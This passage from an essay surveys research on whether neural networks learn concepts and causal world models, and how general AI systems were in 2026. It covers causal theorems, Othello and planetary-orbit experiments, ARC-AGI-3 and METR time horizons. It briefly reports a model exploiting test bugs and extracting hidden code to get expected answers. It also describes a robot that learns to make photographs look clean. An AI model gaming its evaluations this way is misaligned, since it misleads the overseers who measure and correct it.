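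Li's and Cheng's measurements can't meet this test because they describe the shape of the whole representation, not whether a particular concept survives a change of form. Ge and colleagues showed that removing a few tens of features could disrupt a skill, but didn't test whether those features survived a change of form. Bayazit's "boss" feature comes closer, since it works in different languages and even in a different script, but the evidence that the model uses it is an estimate.

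The experiments on opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku come closest, because the researchers changed the features and saw the expected effect in more than one language. They are good evidence that a language model can have some concepts in Constantin's sense, but they don't show that most of its features are like this. *Representations in Motion* (2026) notes that directions for concepts such as truth don't always carry over cleanly from one phrasing to another, even though rephrasing is a much smaller change than switching languages.

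The Haiku experiments also used a finished model, so they can't show when the concept of an opposite formed. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) begins to address such questions by intervening on held-out examples at successive checkpoints. Separating concepts from percepts would also require held-out examples that differ in form from the ones used to find the concept, such as the same question in French instead of English.

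## Whether trained networks contain causal models of the world

A model can have the concept of an opposite, in several languages, without being able to predict the effects of an action. Theorists have proved results that seem to conflict on whether a network can learn to predict those effects. One result says that observing the world is almost never enough to determine what an action would do, while others say that a system that acts well in enough different situations must already have learned this.

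### What watching can't settle

Suppose a doorbell rings in 10% of hours. The dog barks in 90% of those hours and in 10% of the rest, so it barks in 18% of all hours. The bell might make the dog bark, or the barking might bring an angry neighbour to ring the bell. Both explanations fit these figures perfectly, but they predict different results if you press the bell yourself. The chance of barking rises to 90% if the bell causes the barking, but stays at 18% if the barking causes the ringing.

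In 2022 Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the *causal hierarchy theorem*. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), the theorem means that for almost all structural causal models, observations leave some effects of interventions undetermined, because a different model would produce the same observations but different effects. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random would have zero probability of being an exception.

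*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats observation as an intervention that changes nothing, so anyone who knows the effects of every intervention also knows what they would observe.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a fixed-length description is enough to answer every question about observations, but the description needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the system's size. Even infinite observational data wouldn't supply the missing information. These are worst cases, though, and a learner can get around this limit, as the hospital could, by knowing the order of events or seeing the results of a trial.

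### What an agent must know to adapt

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start from success and ask what it requires. Their agent makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and on the state of its environment. An experimenter then changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent has to decide well without any practice. The theorem makes these assumptions:

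- The agent copes with every *local intervention*, which fixes or transforms a variable without reference to the others, and with every random mixture of such interventions. This includes changes to variables the agent can't see.
- No single decision is best in every environment.
- The decision doesn't alter anything in the environment that affects the score. Labelling photographs meets this condition, but steering a robot doesn't.

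If the agent always decides optimally, then for almost all such tasks, an observer who knows only the scoring rule and the agent's decisions can work out the causal graph and all its probabilities for every variable that influences the score.

The proof works by finding the point where the agent changes its decision. In a simple example, the agent bets on whether the dog will bark and gets one point if it is right. The experimenter rings the bell with probability q and otherwise keeps the dog quiet. The agent knows q but not which action the experimenter took. If ringing causes barking 90% of the time, the chance of barking is 0.9q, so the best bet switches from silence to barking when 0.9q = 0.5, or when q is about 0.56. An observer who sees where the agent switches can divide 0.5 by that value of q to recover the 90%. A similar experiment gives the chance of barking when the experimenter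 prevents the bell from ringing. If the two chances differ, the bell affects whether the dog barks. The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the score and works back through their causes.

Real agents make mistakes, which makes the observer's estimate less precise. If the agent's bets may fall short of the best possible average by up to 0.05 points, it could switch anywhere between about 0.53 and 0.58, and the observer's estimate could lie between 0.86 and 0.95. Allowing 0.1 points roughly doubles that range. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, when the shortfall δ is small, the error in each recovered probability is at most γ(δ), which is zero at δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ. The observer may therefore miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to adapt approximately well.

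Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without experimenting on the patients, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it and therefore can't adapt. Their theorem implies that an agent that adapts has learned a causal model, but not that training will produce such an agent.

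The condition is very demanding for language models. Nobody could test a model on every possible change to every relevant variable, and an AI agent that changes files or sends messages violates the assumption that decisions don't affect the environment. That assumption may not be essential, since Richens and Everitt say they made it mainly to simplify the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) also cites a follow-up. According to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", meaning for agents whose decisions affect the environment.

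### What an agent must know to reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state completely, choose from at least two actions, and get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action in one state leads to another never changes. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps, such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger", including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences. On every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

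From such an agent's choices, an observer can estimate the probability P that any given action in any given state leads to any given next state. The error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an action that works 80% of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.19 if n is 11, 0.06 if n is 101 and 0.02 if n is 1,001. Raising δ to 0.5 when n is 101 increases the maximum error only to 0.08. An agent that can follow very long plans must therefore have accurate knowledge of its environment, even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the maximum error at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is nearly five times the probability itself, so a capable agent might know almost nothing about unlikely accidents.

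The proof again relies on finding where the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a button opens a door 80% of the time, and the agent will press it ten times. The agent can aim for the door to open at most r times or more than r times, and its first move must show which it has chosen. When r is 7, the better choice is "more than 7", and when r is 8, it is "at most 8". An observer who sees the agent switch there can infer that the button works between about 74% and 84% of the time. With 100 presses, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

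Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need such a model if it pursues only the immediate result. To open the door on its next move, the agent only has to know which button is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

A test of the method used a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This makes the result more relevant to imperfect agents, though a 20-state environment is far simpler than an office or a hospital. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses one large gap between the theorem and real agents, which rarely observe their whole environment.

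These theorems would show little if almost anything counted as having a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term very loosely, and that on some readings any rule for choosing actions implicitly contains a model. This is a problem for an older result by Conant and Ashby, who claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues explain that the 1970 proof would allow a "model" that does the same thing in every state. The newer theorems are much stronger because they provide a procedure for recovering correct probabilities from the agent's choices, but they don't show that the agent uses those probabilities when it plans.

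Reaching goals also requires less causal knowledge than adapting to change. Suppose a drug changes a patient's temperature and pulse at the same moment. To plan, an agent has to know how likely each combination of temperature and pulse is after each action. It doesn't have to know whether temperature affects pulse or pulse affects temperature, but it would if somebody started cooling the patients.

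### A board inside a network

Researchers can check directly what a network has learned about a small world, because they know how that world works. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-type network on Othello, a game played on an eight-by-eight board. The network saw only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict a legal next move.

"Emergent World Representations" (Li et al., 2022) reports that a network trained to predict legal Othello moves formed an internal representation of the board, which later work found to be linear. When researchers changed a piece in that representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside its training data. This is good evidence that the network did more than memorise sequences of moves, since it was using a board state that it had inferred and never been shown.

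Later experiments gave more mixed evidence. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on Othello would rely on the board when it learned a new task. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network briefly on 100 labelled examples and checked how it labelled others. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. The first two columns below measure these two properties, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is uninformative. For the last column, the network had to learn which colour had more pieces.

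| Transformer | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart | Accuracy on which colour has more pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |

Learning Othello made the network no better at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. One reason, Vafa and colleagues found, is that the network was especially likely to confuse two boards that allowed the same next moves. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong but still drew a position with the correct set of legal moves, so it had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

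They conclude that the networks rely on rules of thumb, but the last column supports a milder reading. Training on Othello greatly helped with a new question about the board, so the network had plenty of information about the board. The test with random labels was also narrow, because it used only openings of up to ten moves that were all rearrangements of one another.

### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

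In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported the experiment on directions around Manhattan, in which closed streets ruined a network's routes. They turned taxi journeys into lists of turns on a real street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The networks nearly always chose a turn that existed and usually found the shortest route. Probes also suggested that they kept track of where the taxi was.

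Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map that the networks' answers implied. Some of its streets ran in physically impossible directions, and others passed above neighbouring streets.

The paper uses a simple game to show how a network can predict so well with such a bad map. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the game, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Checking one move at a time therefore won't reveal that the program has no model of the game. A better test of the map takes two routes to the same intersection and checks that the network accepts the same onward journeys after both. Another takes routes to different intersections and checks that the network correctly identifies which journeys are possible from only one of them.

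The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't explain this failure, because the networks could have learned the map from their data. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network which predicted the valid turns perfectly would have the right map. The networks instead learned something that predicted turns nearly as well but worked much less well when a road was closed.

### Kepler without Newton

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force. Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would make the same step. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions.

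Under Newton's law, gravitational force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The network's answers implied a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network couldn't have learned the mass from its orbit, and the test might seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from every test system in the extra training, which left only the distance to vary within a system. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses. The implied force then at least shrank with distance, but it still followed the wrong formula.

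Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the way the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only partly. A linear probe for position had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The network therefore lacked the reliable distances needed to find a law that depends on distance.

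They therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The transformer then learned Kepler's solution, fitting an ellipse to the whole path so far and continuing along it. When they limited its input to the last few positions, it represented forces, as in Newton's mechanics.

So a general-purpose network can learn the causal law, and one bad result doesn't establish a limit on the method. But the researchers already knew Newton's answer when they chose how much of the past to hide from the network. When it could see much more of the past, the same kind of network learned to continue ellipses instead, and its predictions would not have revealed the difference without an intervention. If the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would drift away for good, but a network that continues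 ellipses would predict that it keeps circling.

All these networks learned from a single kind of record and never took actions. In an additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave three general language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

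### Causal parrots

A language model can say that smoking causes cancer because thousands of people have written it. *Causal Parrots* (2023), by Matej Zečević and colleagues, says in its subtitle that language models "may talk causality but are not causal". On this view, people worked out what causes what, and the model repeats their conclusions. Richens and Everitt note that such models score very well on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers dispute whether they do so by reasoning.

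The suspicion is reasonable, because a question with a well-known answer can't show which of the two explanations is right. *The Causal Description Gap* adds that language models perform unevenly on recent causal tests, and suggests that learning to predict observations may be part of the reason.

But text includes reports of clinical trials, recipes that went wrong, repair manuals and records of what happened after a programmer changed one line of code, so it isn't observational data in the sense of the causal hierarchy theorem. A model could learn from a report of a randomised trial which of the two stories about the hospital is true. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a language model learning causes. Most people learned that smoking causes cancer only by being told, and we don't usually say they are just repeating the fact if they can use it to work out something new.

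A model that only reads still can't run another experiment when two explanations remain.

A system that plays games, uses tools or learns by reinforcement can act and observe the effects. A coding agent, for example, intervenes when it changes a line of code, and sees the effect when it runs the program. Video games provide enormous numbers of such trials cheaply, so developers don't need robots for them. Because the agent chooses its own actions, its data is also largely free of the kind of hidden reasons for treatment that made the hospital's records misleading.

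The ARC-AGI-3 results from 2026 suggest that strong models can learn what actions do by trying them. Rodionov's notes-only agent finished every level of the public games, and it had to discover what each action did unless the games were in the model's training data. Its success is evidence against the idea that such systems can only repeat other people's conclusions, but it doesn't show that the network's weights already contained a causal model, because what the agent discovered was partly in its notes.

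Acting also teaches an agent mostly about the environments in which it can act. It can learn a lot about software by running millions of trials there, but to learn the effects of a new drug, it still needs measurements that people have made or someone to let it run a trial.

### A test that good prediction would fail

The hospital's table could test a model's causal reasoning. The drug and the disease would have invented names, so that the model couldn't rely on a memorised answer. One version would say that the doctors recorded severity before treatment, and the other would say that the "severe" column records a complication the treatment can cause. The numbers are identical, but the hospital should treat everyone in the first version and no one in the second. A model that follows the raw association will advise against treatment both times, and one that has memorised the rule "compare like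 with like" will recommend it both times. Only a model that uses the causal order will change its advice.

Passing would show that a model can reason from a causal story in its prompt. To find out whether it has itself learned a causal model, researchers would have to let it learn how an environment works, change one mechanism that stayed fixed during training, tell it about the change and see whether it adapts immediately. Closing a street and halving the Sun's mass are tests of this kind. Researchers should ask several questions about each change, because a lucky rule of thumb may answer one correctly but is unlikely to give consistent answers to them all.

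If researchers can read the relevant concepts inside a network, they can also change them. If the network has a causal model, changing its representation of a cause should change what it predicts about the effects, while changing its representation of an effect should leave the cause alone. If it has only learned associations, changing either one would tend to change the other. The experiments that replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude, and those that moved pieces on the Othello network's internal board, tested whether the network used a representation, but not whether changes carried over only from cause to effect.

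The theorem of Richens and Everitt requires an agent to succeed under every local change, so no finite series of such tests can satisfy it. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete causal model. For example, handling fifty kinds of road closure is good evidence that an agent knows the streets, but very little evidence of what it would do if the traffic lights failed.

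## How general present systems are, and what else went into them

A good test of adaptation uses rules the system has never seen, and ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known attempt to provide one for the strongest models. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games in the test rely only on ideas such as objects, simple physics and other agents' goals, and avoid words, numbers and even conventions such as green meaning "go". The player gets no instructions, sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and presses keys or clicks on a cell. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. Besides the 25 public games, the foundation has 110 that it doesn't release, according to *Schema* (2026). It uses 55 of these, the "semi-private" set, for its official scores.

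The penalty for using more actions than first-time human players is quadratic, so a system that takes twice as many on a level gets a quarter of the credit. A system that finished every level but took three times as many actions would score about 11%, so you can't tell from a low score what share of the games a system could finish.

In March 2026 the best system scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's common test set-up, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own method of managing its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the second set-up, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games.

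This result is the strongest piece of evidence for generality, but it is narrower than it looks. The games have fixed goals and involve no chance. The model receives each frame as text, so even a perfect score is not evidence that it can interpret images. Astra is also efficient only in the number of actions it takes. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game over 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize calls the result a step change but doesn't call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

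### Chollet's forecast

François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, has made a claim that we can check against these results. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a trained network as a static store of patterns and small programs. He says a prompt retrieves one of them, but the network can't combine them into a new program when a task requires one. He writes that a language model is "helpless" when shown something with no direct equivalent in its training data.

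Chollet's main evidence came from the first ARC test, a 2019 set of grid puzzles, each with a few worked examples. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4.5, language models became about 50,000 times larger, but their scores rose only from 0% to around 10%. He expects a reader of his book to score above 95%.

Chollet made an exception for systems that adapt during the test, for example by searching through many chains of reasoning. OpenAI's o3 did this in December 2024 and scored 76% on the first ARC test at about $200 per puzzle, or 88% at more than $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet saw signs of real adaptability in that result. But o3 did badly on the harder second ARC test, and he concluded that new methods would be needed, probably a search over explicit programs.

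The forecast has failed if "language model" means the products people use under that name in late 2026, since Astra worked out nearly all of a set of unpublished games. But it has held up so far if the term means a network that has only been pretrained. The foundation reported in April 2026 that such networks still did poorly even on the 2019 puzzles.

The way Astra succeeded also partly supports Chollet's view. As it played, it wrote notes in a compact code of its own, listing where things were, what each control did and which changes to make in which order. These notes look a lot like the improvised programs he thought a general system would need. But he also thought deep learning had almost no ability to produce that kind of abstraction, and a trained network wrote these notes.

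A sceptic could reply that Astra had practised on similar games. The foundation suspects that models did this for its earlier tests. While solving one of the older puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)", using the test's own numbering of colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, keep the solutions that check out and train on them. The foundation tried to make this harder by requiring the new games to differ from one another. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions, the games were probably too alike. Even so, a model could get better at this kind of game through practice, and ARC Prize's analysis of Astra's play doesn't cover how OpenAI trained it. Astra would still have had to discover each new game's rules, but practice would make its result weaker evidence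 about other kinds of task.

### Tasks measured in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean the model works for five hours or could take over five hours of somebody's job.

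The horizon has grown faster than even people who study it expected. In January 2026, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative, but warned against taking the new estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

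The interval is so wide because the model could do nearly all of the tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, you need plenty of tasks that it fails. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed how long a human would take rather than measuring it.

Cheating made the estimates even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had tried in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

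METR has since extended the test with much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), sums up the position fairly. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

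### Work without an answer key

Software tests and puzzle games give a system quick, exact feedback on whether it has succeeded. Results are much more modest in most jobs, which don't provide such feedback.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real internal research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

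Those figures suggest that the agents' 50% horizon on this work was about two hours in October, whereas more than six months earlier METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours on METR's own tasks. The models and the ways of estimating human time differ, so the ratio means little. But a shorter horizon on real work is what you would expect if benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones.

Outside checks give similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents pursue research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected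 both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that carrying out a study and reaching a conclusion that an expert accepts are separate abilities.

The newest models do better on professional tasks with a clear brief. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). That is reliable enough to help an analyst who checks the answers, but it would be a poor record for an analyst working unsupervised.

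### An umbrella that looks like a kite

Vision and language networks represent broad categories similarly but differ much more in detail, and one experiment shows that this mismatch can cause failures in a system that combines them. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) took a vision network and a language model that had each already learned certain concepts, such as umbrellas and pizza. They joined the two by training on captioned pictures, but left out all those involving these concepts.

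| Combined model | Concept left out | Concept included |
|---|---|---|
| 210 million weights | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| 7 billion weights | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The percentages show how often the combined model named the concept in a new picture. The larger model described a pizza as a large round pie with a crust, and an umbrella as a colourful kite. It could evidently detect the object and had the word in its vocabulary, but it could not reliably connect the two.

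Gideoni and colleagues argue that bigger models won't fix this, because pictures and captions contain different information. They may be right about perfect agreement, but their experiment suggests that training on the missing pairs of pictures and captions would help. This works for umbrellas but is harder for things people seldom photograph and describe together, such as a three-legged chicken, which models may report as having two legs because chickens normally do.

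In a second experiment, the researchers trained 37 combined models that differed only in their vision network. Models whose vision and language networks agreed more made fewer mistakes in counting altered objects and in simple geometry, but not in visual puzzles that mainly require reasoning. They haven't yet shown that improving the agreement reduces the mistakes. All these models are far smaller than the leading models.

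Physical skill is harder to assess, because the published successes come from prepared settings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, but the place and the parts were known in advance. Chollet's example of broader ability is a robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The factory result doesn't show that a robot can do this, and the gap is part of why LeCun wants machines to learn from video. Present systems look considerably more general under definitions that leave out physical skill, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, than under definitions that include it.

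### What produced the ability

Astra is a network that learned from a great deal of text, but it is also the product of later training, long reasoning and a particular test set-up. ARC Prize varied two of these separately, running the same model at six levels of reasoning effort in both set-ups:

| Reasoning effort | Common set-up | Developer's memory management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
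| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the common set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With OpenAI's memory management, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when the history grows too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in OpenAI's set-up than at maximum effort in the common one.

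Longer reasoning mattered a lot in one column and hardly at all in the other, probably because a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work the game out again each time, and more effort helps it do that. The score of 35.2% with no reasoning, twice the score at low effort, doesn't fit this explanation neatly. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same two changes (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

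TNW's headline goes too far, though, because the model matters too. In the common set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Even with its memory intact, Sol scored far below Astra, although on a different set of games. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those results differ in both model and set-up, so the comparison can't show what either contributed.

Tools can also add a great deal. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote its own maze solver, a model of the moving guards and a program that checked its predictions against what happened. But in Rodionov's experiments, agents that only kept notes nearly matched those that maintained a checked program, which suggests that the strongest models depend less on any prescribed tool.

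It is much harder to say how much of the improvement from one model to the next comes from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning. The cleanest way to find out would be to give copies of one pretrained network different amounts of reinforcement learning and test them all on the same unfamiliar tasks. None of these comparisons does that for a leading model, so the evidence is indirect.

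Some of the evidence that reinforcement learning played a large role comes from Chollet's figures. Pretrained networks reached about 10% on the 2019 puzzles after a 50,000-fold increase in scale, whereas o3, which combined later training with long reasoning, reached 76%. The pattern of successes also fits, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Progress has been fastest in coding and mathematics, where that is possible, and slowest where success is a matter of judgement. The timing fits too. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) puts recent growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget, because that share can't then keep rising so quickly.

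These systems still depend on pretraining. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks present reasoning models can automate a field only if pretraining has given the network enough knowledge of it and answers can be checked exactly. Li and colleagues' result on mathematics problems also suggests that reinforcement learning partly selects among approaches the network already had.

Learning from pictures seems to contribute least to the headline results, since ARC-AGI-3 is given to models as text and METR's original tasks are mostly software. On this evidence, learning language supplies knowledge that everything else builds on, but learning to recognise objects and predict text hasn't been enough alone for any system to adapt well to unfamiliar tasks. The weaker version of the scaling argument, in which developers add goal-directed training to perception and language, describes what happened much better.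 Scaling's supporters can fairly reply that this training was more gradient descent on the same kind of network and didn't require a new theory of intelligence.

### Why forecasters disagree

Informed people changed their views in opposite directions after the results of autumn 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks events are moving very fast. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) discusses a METR investigation that found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range was about 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks,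 which would best show whether the extrapolation is reasonable.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that OpenAI's internal data show a far shorter horizon on real work. At an 80% success rate, that horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

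The same figures can support both views. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, which is very fast, but they still failed more than half the time.

The disagreement is partly about what is being forecast. Recursive self-improvement requires a system that can do AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers, but not one that can make coffee in a strange kitchen. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system that can learn every skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. In April, its foundation considered machines that adapt well enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations "still well outside our reach". *METR time horizons now 10x year* suggests a median of three years to AGI. Someone could accept that the METR trend will continue and still reject that estimate by using ARC Prize's definition.

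General capability has no agreed scale. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026), argues that benchmark scores can rank models but don't measure how much better one is than another. A small gain on a test might correspond to an enormous gain in real ability, or to almost none. Any success rate above zero at something like making scientific breakthroughs would transform the world, while a system that is right 90% of the time may be useless for work that nobody checks. If Lewis is right, a steeper curve of benchmark scores doesn't settle whether progress is accelerating, because the answer depends on the units.

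OpenAI's series measures completed work by the hours it would take people, which avoids part of this problem, though the company grades its own agents. Over the next year, the most informative results will probably be success rates on the longest real tasks and on the kinds of work where agents now do worst. Mowshowitz's view implies that these rates should rise quickly, while Naam's implies that they should keep falling further behind the benchmarks.

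## What the path implies for risk if networks learn human concepts

Rapid progress would be less alarming if networks came to understand what people want as they became more capable, and acted on it. Some researchers think this could happen without much special effort. If the world divides into natural categories that almost any good learner finds, a network will form many of the concepts people have, including concepts of human values. Developers would then only have to train the network to act on concepts it already had, rather than write those values down.

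### Trees and human values

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, set out this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020), starting with the example of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but anyone who wanted to use it to grow more trees would first have to specify which molecules made up a tree. This step is often unnecessary with a neural network, because a single unit or direction inside it responds to trees.

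Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps whatever about a thing matters far away from it. If X is the exact state of the tree, S(X) is the summary and Y is something far away, then

P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | S(X))

Somebody across a field can see how tall a tree is, but not where each molecule in its leaves is. A network can't process every detail, so it predicts better if it keeps the height and discards the positions of the molecules. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, networks with different designs and data should therefore learn much the same summaries.

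Human values are a less clear case. Wentworth thinks that "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that it includes people's values, much as "tree" includes a branching pattern. In 2020 he gave about a 70% chance that networks trained to predict would contain a simple representation of human values. He later gave at least an 85% chance to the narrower claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but was less certain about the values themselves. The evidence on shared representations partly supports his view, since vision and language networks represent broad categories similarly but details much less so, and a value such as fairness often depends on details.

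Training a network to act on its representation of human values is harder, because any data about what people want is only a proxy for what they want. Suppose people rate a cleaning robot by looking at photographs of the room. The robot could learn to clean the room or to make the photograph look clean. If its network already represents what people want, and the ratings are rough, using that representation may be the easiest way to score well. But if the ratings are precise enough to reveal how people produce them, the network can score even higher by learning what looks good in a photograph.

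Wentworth acknowledges that there may be no level of precision that teaches the network what people want without also teaching it how they give ratings. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of working, which puts the whole path at about 10%. He expected the path to fail mostly because a network could have the right concept and still learn to pursue something else.

### Happiness or smiling faces

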